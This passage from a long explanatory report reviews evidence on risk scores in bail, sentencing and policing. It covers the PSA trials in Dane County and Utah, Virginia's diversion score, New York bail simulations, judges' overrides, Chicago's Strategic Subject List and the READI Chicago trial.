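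Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solved this problem for the comparison between a judge with the PSA and a judge without it. Because cases were randomly assigned, both halves contain, apart from chance, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 80 in every 100, and the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 80 without the tool and 63 with it. Needless cash bail then falls from 20 to 17. The drop would be 3 whatever the share was, so the researchers only need to count the people in each half who got signature bonds and stayed out of trouble.

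The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests in the interim data, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 76% of cases when the PSA was available and 70% when it was not. Providing the PSA did not significantly change the rate of needless cash bail or mistaken release, and the judge showed no clear skill in choosing when to override it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been final. No case in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible answers. Even so, the tool alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did, particularly on non-white people. Whether the judge does better overall depends on how the errors are weighted. The judge does better if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that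 leads to a violent offence. For a release that leads to a missed court date, the threshold is 1.63. The tool alone was not clearly better at any weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

This result partly reflects Dane County's own framework. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of people, far more than the judge imposed, and the county could have lowered that figure by rewriting its framework without changing the scores. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model much weaker than those of 2026, and it was also harsher than the judge.

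They then looked for cases in which the PSA was worth showing to the judge. It helped only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

### Utah: the same tool in stricter courts

A second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a short sworn statement from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they choose to look up online. They also saw the PSA for a random half of defendants. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,855 cases, using only each person's first arrest during the trial.

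The tool recommended release without cash bail about as often in Utah as in Dane County, but the judges were very different.

| | Dane County (interim data) | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judge released without cash bail, PSA not shown | 75% | 18% |
| Judge released without cash bail, PSA shown | 74% | 24% |

In Dane County the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, while in Utah they were far more lenient. To predict whether the tool will increase releases, a county therefore needs to look first at what its judges already do.

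Utah's judges set cash bail for most people whom the PSA recommended for release, even when they could see the recommendation. The share was 72% when they could see it and 80% when they could not. These orders don't directly determine who stays in jail. Some people pay cash bail and leave, while others stay in custody after a release order because of another case or an immigration hold.

Even so, the shift was useful if it didn't lead to more crime, and there is little sign that it did. Imai and colleagues give two-year rearrest rates for each combination of recommendation and decision. Combined, these show that about 16% of people without the PSA were rearrested, compared with 17% with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, though a small increase in crime is still possible. Roughly five more people in every 100 avoided cash bail with the PSA.

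### The triage score: who would respond

Imai and colleagues think that the trouble with risk scores goes deeper than weak prediction. A risk score estimates what a person will do if the court does nothing. A judge also needs to know what the same person will do if the court acts. They divide defendants into four types:

| Type | New arrest if released without cash bail? | New arrest if the judge sets cash bail? |
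|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Cash bail prevents an arrest only for the preventable type. It burdens safe people without preventing any arrest, and it makes things worse for the backlash type, who might, for example, lose a job after a week in jail and then steal. "Hopeless" is a harsh label for people whom cash bail does not deter, since some of them might respond well to drug treatment.

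A triage score estimates how likely a person is to belong to each type. An example with two invented defendants, A and B, illustrates how this differs from a risk score when a court is considering supervision.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 55% | 55% |
| Preventable | 25% | 5% |
| Backlash | 5% | 5% |
| Hopeless | 15% | 35% |
| Risk without supervision (preventable + hopeless) | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with supervision (backlash + hopeless) | 20% | 40% |

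A risk score puts person A and person B at 40% and leads to the same recommendation for both. But supervision would halve A's risk and leave B's unchanged.

The court still has to decide whether the benefit to A justifies supervision. Say that a new offence does 100 units of harm and supervision does 10, counting both its expense and the burden on the defendant. Leaving A alone has an expected harm of 40. Supervising A has an expected harm of 30, with 10 from the supervision and 20 from offences that happen anyway, so the court should supervise A. For B, the expected harm is 40 without supervision and 50 with it, so the court should leave B alone. A court that acts on the risk score in the usual way ignores offences that happen despite supervision. It compares 10 with 40 for each defendant, and so would supervise both.

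Suppose the court also objects to interfering with someone who would have been fine, and counts 20 more units of harm whenever that happens. A has a 60% chance of being such a person, which adds 12 units and brings the expected harm of supervising A to 42, slightly more than the 40 for doing nothing. The change in the court's values has changed the right decision, even though the forecast is the same. Imai and colleagues call this extra harm "regret."

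Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each person gets only one decision. The calculation above still works because it depends only on the risk with and without supervision, not on the exact mix of types. Imai and colleagues restrict the costs to a form that keeps this true in general. They also assume that they have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the risk of a new arrest. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because the judges worked from files and the researchers obtained the same documents. It could still fail if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

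With these tools they compared decisions made with and without the PSA under many sets of values. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of other values for which the PSA improved decisions, as expected of a tool that made judges more lenient. A small amount of regret widened that range further. Larger amounts had less effect, because in their set-up regret also counts against releasing someone whom cash bail would have kept out of trouble.

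Whether the PSA helped in Utah depends on how much harm cash bail does. The evidence that detention leads to more guilty pleas is a reason to consider that harm large, at least for people who can't pay. This argument gives little support to the PSA in Dane County, where it did not reduce the use of cash bail.

The choice of framework also affected the recommended policy. For missed court dates, some sets of values led to a recommendation of much less cash bail once the analysis included the dates that people miss despite paying. Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for courts to use. Building one would require a court to state openly how many needless bail orders it would accept to prevent one crime, and the developer would need good data on how people respond to each option.

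### Effects elsewhere

A score can also change decisions only temporarily. Travis County, Texas, began using a different tool, the pretrial part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, on 14 January 2013. The share of defendants booked into jail who got a research-based score rose from zero to more than 75% in one day. The tool drew on an interview as well as criminal records, and its six inputs included employment, stable housing and drug abuse.

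In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared people booked just before and just after the change. The county had not advertised the date, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and release without payment rose by 6.5%. Violent crime before trial did not increase, although there were some signs that non-violent crime did. In their 2018 working paper, the gains appeared to go mainly to poor defendants, who are the least able to afford bail.

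Neither gain lasted more than two months. Judges may have paid attention to the scores while they were new and then gone back to old habits, but the study design cannot establish the cause. A county that evaluated the tool after six weeks would have seen much better results than one that waited a year.

Studies of adoption in other places disagree. In June 2014, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, introduced the PSA along with other changes to bail policy. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that the research organisation MDRC studied more than 60,000 people there and found less use of money bail, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. The county did not assign the tool at random, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the other changes. Sloan and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of Kentucky by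 Megan Stevenson, who concluded that risk scores there changed bail decisions and led to more missed court dates and more crime before trial.

More randomized evidence should exist by now. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab (2019) described a trial of the PSA in Polk and Linn counties, Iowa, with two years of random assignment and two more of follow-up. It started in 2018, so the data should have been complete by about 2022, but final results do not appear to be public. Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* promised that the study there would examine days in jail as well as crime and missed hearings. In January 2024 the lab told Dane County that it was checking whether its two explanations held at the other sites and would report the combined results. Those results would show whether the estimate that only 5% of people are deterrable, which comes from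 one county with unusually lenient judges, applies more widely.

### What to establish before adopting a tool

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out what an agency should do before it buys or uses a system that makes predictions or recommendations. A task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, produced it. Agencies have to define the problem in measurable terms before considering a tool. They should write down how the tool is supposed to solve it, what must be true for that to work and why a simpler remedy would not be enough.

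In Dane County, the second question would have been the valuable one. The PSA could reduce crime or missed hearings there only if bail changed people's behaviour, and the county could have investigated that before introducing the score. If bail deters hardly anyone, a bail score is a poor use of money, which might do more good if spent on outreach to people likely to miss court.

Next, the agency classifies the tool by risk and by opportunity. Anything that influences bail counts as a substantial risk. The opportunity is substantial only if pilots or independent research support the promised improvement, and the agency must compare that improvement with the best other use of the same resources. The advice for tools with substantial risk and little opportunity is "generally avoid". On the published evidence, the PSA would probably fall into that category in a county like Dane. A county with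 judges as strict as Utah's would have a better case for using it.

An agency that goes ahead with a bail tool should have experts independent of both the vendor and the agency test it on representative data and compare it with other approaches. It should also run a pilot, decide beforehand what would count as success, and formally decide afterwards whether to continue. Whether Dane County's trial counts as a success depends on the measure used. The tool moved decisions towards its recommendations, but it did not reduce crime, missed hearings or days in jail.

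Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, presents three worked examples of the framework, on police reports, public defenders and prison classification, but none yet on bail. The framework calls for a full reassessment of substantial-risk tools every year. A year would have been long enough for Travis County to notice that its fall in detention had disappeared.

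## Bail in New York and sentencing in Virginia: predicted gains and what judges did

The randomized trials of the PSA found small effects or none. Much of the hope that prediction could do better comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of whether a machine-learning model could choose whom to release on bail better than New York City's judges.

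### New York: a simulated gain

Bail suits this comparison because the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, mainly missing court. The model consisted of gradient boosted trees, which are decision trees built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

To compare the model with the judges, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They relied on the fact that the court assigned cases to judges at random and that some judges released far more people than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants.

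| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 |
| Model, choosing among the lenient judge's 900 | 800 | 90 |

The two caseloads are alike, so the strict judge has in effect jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevented 23 missed court dates. Suppose the extra 100 were instead the people with the model's highest scores among the 900 the lenient judge released. Because all 900 went free, we can count how many of those 100 missed court without guessing how jailed people would have behaved. If 45 did, jailing them would have prevented 45 missed dates with the same number of jail beds.

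This method can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter. A citywide policy would also release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and the researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved. They ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much those people differed from released defendants with similar records.

The model would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

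The model was not used to decide any real cases. All of these figures come from a simulation in which its ranking, rather than a judge, determines who is released.

The study also shows how judges go wrong. They had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people at 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky defendants arrested for something minor and detain safe ones facing serious charges. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk instead of choosing the next-riskiest people. A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model learns a judge's usual habits and drops the departures from them, so those departures probably did more harm than good.

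But a judge who jails a low-risk person may know something that isn't in the file, or may care about something besides missed court dates, so the decision doesn't prove that the judge misread the risk. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the New York data with a method developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether judges' decisions are consistent with pursuing their own aims, using accurate predictions and some extra information about the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Rambachan's published estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide only where judges made such mistakes produced better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Letting the model decide every case produced better or worse results than the judges did, depending on how bad one considers jail to be.

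### Virginia: the same incarceration and no less crime

Virginia tried a policy close to the one the New York figures support. The state voted to abolish parole in 1994, which meant longer prison stays for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, explains that the state adopted a risk score to offset the cost by keeping nonviolent offenders out of prison. From the early 2000s, courts across the state calculated the score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies. Anyone who scored below a cutoff got a recommendation for "diversion", meaning a sentence without jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

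Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first checked whether the score influenced judges by comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score did influence judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

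They then estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing eligible defendants with felony defendants whom the score did not cover, before and after its introduction. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, any change in the difference between them is the effect of the score. The online appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) gives estimates from about 64,600 cases. The ranges below are calculated from its standard errors.

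| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed or imprisoned (79% before) | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.3% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years (19% before) | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

Each estimate is in the unwanted direction but small enough to be due to chance. The data rule out a worthwhile fall in reoffending, unless something else was raising it among eligible defendants at the same time. With different comparison groups, the estimated increase in reoffending ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

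This result is puzzling because judges had moved jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have prevented some crime at no extra cost. Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff to test one possible explanation, that prison made the high-risk people more dangerous. They found that incarceration instead reduced new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing.

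Part of the explanation is that the score predicted poorly, with an AUC of only 0.579. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest using many more facts, including race, and it reached 0.591, so better software would hardly have helped. They suspect the figures are low because everyone scored had committed a similar, fairly minor felony, which leaves few easy comparisons between obviously safe and obviously dangerous people.

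The rest of their explanation is about age. Young people reoffend more, so nearly every risk score counts youth heavily against a defendant. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame, and judges in Virginia continued to do so. Among defendants with the same judge, risk score and sentencing guidelines recommendation, young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter.

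Use of the score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. The policy was meant to reduce imprisonment, and judges' overrides protected many young people from its harsher recommendations, but they also removed much of the policy's potential to reduce crime.

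Statewide, there was no sign that the score changed racial disparities, though a moderate lengthening of Black defendants' sentences is still possible. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. In the comparison that showed leniency toward young defendants, Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer. Some of that difference could reflect case details missing from the data.

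Stevenson and Doleac also simulated a Virginia in which judges always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the paper (2024), they conclude that fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but that young people's sentences would have been longer. Reoffending would have been slightly higher, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. How much incarceration falls depends on what courts do with low-risk people whom the guidelines would send to prison. It falls by 19 percentage points if every low-risk defendant goes free, and by 7 if those facing prison get a year in jail instead. These simulations are cruder than New York's, because they assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score.

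Virginia's disappointing result is fairly typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The most favourable evidence it cites is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, with pooled odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending (below 1 means a reduction). But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis's authors rated the evidence as weak.

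### When judges override the score

When a Virginia judge overrides the score, it is hard to tell whether the judge made a mistake or chose to be merciful, because a sentence serves several purposes. Bail serves fewer, so overrides are easier to evaluate there. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had used a bail score for years and often departed from it.

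The method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a strict judge doesn't look skilful merely by jailing more people. Suppose a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 70 miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those would have done either, the judge's departures from the scores made outcomes worse.

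Some of the algorithm's 70 are people whom this judge jailed, so the 11 is an estimate. Here, too, chance largely determined which judge got which case. For defendants below a given score, Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct among those released varied with the share each judge released. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases them all. The estimate depends on how the trend continues beyond the data, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

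Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and the other 10% did better than it did. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The better judges differed from the rest in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. They were more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to demand money. They overrode the score about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who appeared similar. They were no more experienced, and few had worked in law enforcement.

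The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They tended to detain people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of risk. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release. In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) also compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. Relative to the algorithm, the weaker judges widened the gap in release rates between the two groups, while the better judges generally narrowed it.

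The finding that most overrides do harm is well supported. The description of a good judge is less certain because it is based on 10% of the sample, or about six of the 62 judges Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. The judge in the Dane County PSA trial also showed no clear skill in choosing when to override.

A court could press judges to follow the score more often. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, examined what happened in cases before judges who already did. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time, while 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. Those who disagreed often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. Half of the variation between judges was not explained by anything the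 researchers could observe, so a defendant's freedom may depend a good deal on which judge hears the case.

Judges who followed the tool's recommendations closely released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom followed them, but the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that more people could go free with no loss of public safety if the reluctant judges followed it more often.

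That inference is reasonable if the two groups of judges see similar defendants and the reluctant judges would make equally good choices once they complied. It also applies only to recommendations to release. Judges told to obey recommendations to detain might well jail more people.

### Kentucky: a recommendation as cover

A recommendation can protect a judge as well as inform the decision. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends can do a judge far more damage than jailing someone harmless. If a person released with a low score reoffends, the judge can cite the score to defend the decision.

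Stevenson and Doleac suspect that this is why a second Virginia score, for sex offenders, had the opposite of its intended effect. The state designed it to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders, without recommending shorter ones for low scores. People just above its cutoff did get sentences 34% longer than people just below. But sentences for sex offenders as a whole fell, apparently because judges felt safer being lenient with those who weren't scored as high-risk. Stevenson and Doleac call this guess the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

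Kentucky provides better evidence. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, which separates the effect of the advice from that of the prediction. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it.

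That effect is large compared with most in this field, and a court could get it without improving its forecasts. The wording of the recommendation and the threshold officials choose may therefore matter as much as the AUC.

Scores can also give judges cover for harsher decisions. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, where a bail hearing typically lasts about five minutes. The judges cited scores selectively, to justify harsh conditions that they had other reasons to impose, such as a heavy caseload or public scrutiny. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, and judges may not describe their own habits accurately. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. That is far more than one would expect from RAND's records, though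 the courts and tools may differ.

A score's influence can also fade. Esthappan summarizes an earlier evaluation by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of their score rose sharply, then fell as sharply as official support for it faded. Stevenson and Doleac saw a decline in Virginia too, and in Travis County the gains disappeared within two months. An earlier policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), which uses Kentucky and Virginia as case studies, warns that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges defer to the software too much, so that common fear looks misplaced on this evidence.

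### Mistake or mercy

Some researchers conclude that judges waste accurate predictions. Others reply that judges pursue legitimate aims that the score leaves out. Which view is right depends largely on what the law requires of judges.

Judges are supposed to consider blame as well as risk when sentencing. A judge who gives a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old with the same record may know that the 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies mistook some of this leniency for poor prediction and so overestimated what algorithms could add. They expect that the same reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, even though those are supposed to concern only risk.

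In bail cases, it is harder to argue that judges gave up the predicted gains for the sake of some other aim. The law where Angelova and colleagues did their study allows judges to consider only what bears on misconduct before trial, and the comparison already accounts for differences in how many people judges prefer to release. They found much the same pattern within groups of similar age, race, education and charge, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Another aim would have to be consistent with all these results, and with judges counting an unrelated defendant's arrest against the next person in court. Rambachan's estimate for New York is lower, at 20% of judges, but it is a minimum because the method counts decisions as mistakes only when it can find no other explanation for them.

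In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. Mercy can't explain that gap either, because judges who were correcting the score for biased policing would have given Black defendants shorter sentences.

Both explanations are partly true, and they call for different remedies. Training may reduce error, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can pay before setting bail. They also suggest looking for ways to constrain the least skilled judges while leaving the best ones free to depart from the score. Training won't change much where the problem is conflicting aims. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that any score can bring about a reform that judges oppose unless judges face real consequences for departing from it.

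A court could require judges to justify overrides only when they are harsher than the recommendation. Judges could still be lenient with young defendants, but would have to explain why they jailed people whom the score rates as low risk. RAND's results suggest that such a rule would do little harm at the bail stage. It might do more harm at sentencing, since incarceration in Virginia prevented some reoffending.

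Nobody knows how much a better model would improve outcomes. Most of the tools used so far are simple points tables, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could not tell whether the modest results are due to these particular tools, and whether machine learning of the kind simulated in New York would do better in a real courtroom.

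## Chicago and Johnson County: predictions used for policing and for offering help

Bail and sentencing scores apply to people who already have a case before a judge. Police forces and social services also score people who face no charge, and the consequences depend on who has the scores and how they use them. Chicago allows an unusually close comparison because, between 2017 and 2019, its police department and a programme called READI Chicago both used police records to predict who would be involved in gun violence, as a victim or an offender, over the next 18 months. The police used their predictions to help decide whom to watch, warn and prosecute, while READI used its own to offer men jobs and therapy.

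### The Chicago police list

The department developed its Strategic Subject List with the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for the research organisation RAND. That version scored people with arrest records on only two facts. The first was how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims. The second was how many homicide victims were one step further away, linked to them by a third person who had been arrested with each of them.

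The formula counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It was quadratic, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. For people with many links, it produced estimates thousands of times higher than the general public's risk of being killed. The designers did not trust numbers that large and capped the score at "500+".

This score estimated the danger to the person listed. The police had no measure of whether that person was a danger to anyone else.

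In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people who seemed likely to be killed, with almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. Most commanders had told officers to contact listed people, by visiting them at home or approaching them if they came across them. Over two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences and releasing them straight away. In one district, the commander visited listed people with someone from a non-profit organisation that could arrange services.

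The department refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history, links and risk score, and adjusted for the remaining differences.

Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed over the following year. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared. But the researchers found similar or larger falls when they reran the analysis with each of the six previous months as the start date, so the decline had begun before the list did.

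Listed people did attract more police attention. They were about 50% more likely than the matched comparison group to have a contact card, the form on which officers record an encounter. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is uncertain because it is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group.

The police attributed the extra arrests to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. This fits the finding that extra contact on the street did not account for the arrests. If the people arrested were guilty, victims and their families gained something. But the study does not report whether any of the nine was convicted, and officers who start from a list will tend to find their suspects on it. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that the list had provoked shootings, but they couldn't rule it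 out because the records lacked the date of the shooting in four of the nine cases.

The list also did poorly at identifying future victims. In the year after it appeared, 405 people were killed in Chicago, and three of them were on it. Those three were 0.7% of the people listed, a rate 233 times that of the average resident. Because homicide is so rare, a list can do far better than guessing and still be wrong about nearly everyone on it.

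According to Fortune (2016), the department replied that RAND had studied an early version that had since "evolved greatly", and that race was not an input. The designers claimed that a later version was much more accurate, and that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

### The inspector general's criticisms

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five, although the department had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work.

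By July 2018 the department had scores for 399,412 people. It scored everyone officers had arrested at least once in a four-year period, including people with no history of violence. Version five took into account a person's age at their latest arrest, the times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, whether they were becoming more or less involved in crime, and any gang affiliation. The department could have a score for someone arrested for speeding but not for a gunshot victim with no arrest record, even though the system was supposed to find potential victims.

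Officers could use the scores to choose people for a "custom notification", which was meant to connect them with social services. But under the department's rules, a person who had received a notification could face harsher charges if arrested again. District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for selecting people for tougher prosecution. In March 2015, officers began writing scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read.

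The inspector general called the scores unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person's score stayed the same whatever they did. The scores also counted arrests that had led to no charge, or to an acquittal, as if the person had committed the crime. Combined with the rule on harsher charges, this meant the police might in effect punish people for offences no court had found them guilty of.

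Few people in the department understood what a score meant. One intelligence officer told the inspectors that everyone who had one was a gang member, but the department's data confirmed this for only 16% of them. Every sworn officer could look the scores up, and nobody monitored who did. Senior staff said no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office did, and the police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors and the mayor's office.

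The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said that the police should never have used these databases, which held a disproportionate number of people of colour. The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that the racial make-up of the people scored matched that of people arrested in the city. Leaving race out of the formula could not change that, because people were added to the database when they were arrested.

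Approaching high-risk people may still be worthwhile despite the failure in Chicago. In focused deterrence, police and community groups warn a small number of people while offering them services. The R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. Saunders and colleagues note that the earlier programmes chose people through local knowledge rather than software, and that the studies mostly tracked crime in an area rather than what happened to the people approached.

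### READI Chicago: jobs and therapy

READI (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) began in Chicago in 2017, after the city's homicide rate rose 60%. It offered men up to 18 months of paid work, starting with jobs such as cleaning parks at $11 an hour. Three mornings a week, they attended group cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts that lead them into fights and to practise other responses. Staff also referred participants to housing, drug treatment and legal services.

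*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) tested an offer of help in a randomized trial with 2,456 men. A machine-learning model trained on police records identified half of the men. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred another 878, and the rest were leaving jail or on parole. The researchers then chose at random which men would get the offer.

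About 35% of the men had already been shot at least once, and they averaged 17 previous arrests. Over the next 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men, which was 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan and 2.7 times the rate for men of similar age in the same neighbourhoods. Despite this danger and their distrust of institutions, 55% of the men offered the programme started it.

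The trial found no clear effect on its primary outcome, an index of serious violence that the researchers had chosen in advance. The index gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. The estimated effect of participation was a drop of 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

The three parts did not all move in the same direction.

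| Effect of taking part in READI | Change per 100 men | Percentage change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot or killed | −1.3 | −12% | 0.83 |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −2.2 | −65% | 0.13 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +0.6 | +11% | 0.73 |

The fall in arrests for shootings and homicides is large and, on its own, significant by the usual standard (p = 0.05). After adjustment for testing three outcomes, the p-value rises to 0.13. The number of arrests is also small. The control group had about 33, and the estimated effect is about 15 fewer in the group that got offers. The original plan counted these arrests together with those for other serious violence, but Bhatt and colleagues separated the two after seeing how much danger the men were in. This was sensible for a programme about shootings and barely affects the index, but it is another reason for caution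 about the 65%.

Arrests are also a poor record of shootings. In 2016, Chicago police made an arrest in only 26% of homicides and 5% of non-fatal shootings. These low arrest rates should not bias the comparison unless READI changed a man's chance of being caught, but they leave the trial with few arrests to count.

In an analysis they had planned in advance, Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. Measured this way, READI prevented between $182,000 and $916,000 of harm per participant (p = 0.03 for the lower figure), at a net cost of about $52,000. This result is clearer than the index result because a killing counts for far more than a robbery, and the largest estimated reductions were in the most costly crimes. A city whose top priority is preventing shootings has some reason to fund the programme on this evidence, though it can't be confident that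 READI reduces violence overall.

The trial did not measure well-being, and the researchers considered it impossible to survey the control group. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 99 current and former participants in 2022. Many said they had joined for the pay but stayed because the therapy and the staff made their lives better. Many also described growing numb to violence and distrusting anyone outside a small circle. The interviews were limited by their heavy reliance on one site, North Lawndale, which was home to 78 of the 106 people interviewed (seven of the 106 had not taken part in READI). In the trial, North Lawndale was the only one of READI's three sites where the estimated effect was an increase in serious violence.

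### The model against the outreach workers

READI randomized the men referred by the model separately from the men referred by outreach workers, which made it possible to compare the two ways of finding people.

| | Referred by the model | Referred by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the trial | 1,232 | 878 |
| Predicted chance of involvement in a violent gun crime within 18 months | 14% | 9% |
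| Actual rate in the control group | 17% | 15% |
| Started the programme when offered | 37% | 78% |
| Effect of participation on the violence index (standard deviations) | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted p-value | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The men referred by outreach workers were involved in gun crime nearly as often as the men the model chose, and were shot or killed slightly more often, even though their police records made them look much safer. The outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in those records, such as who was in the middle of a dispute.

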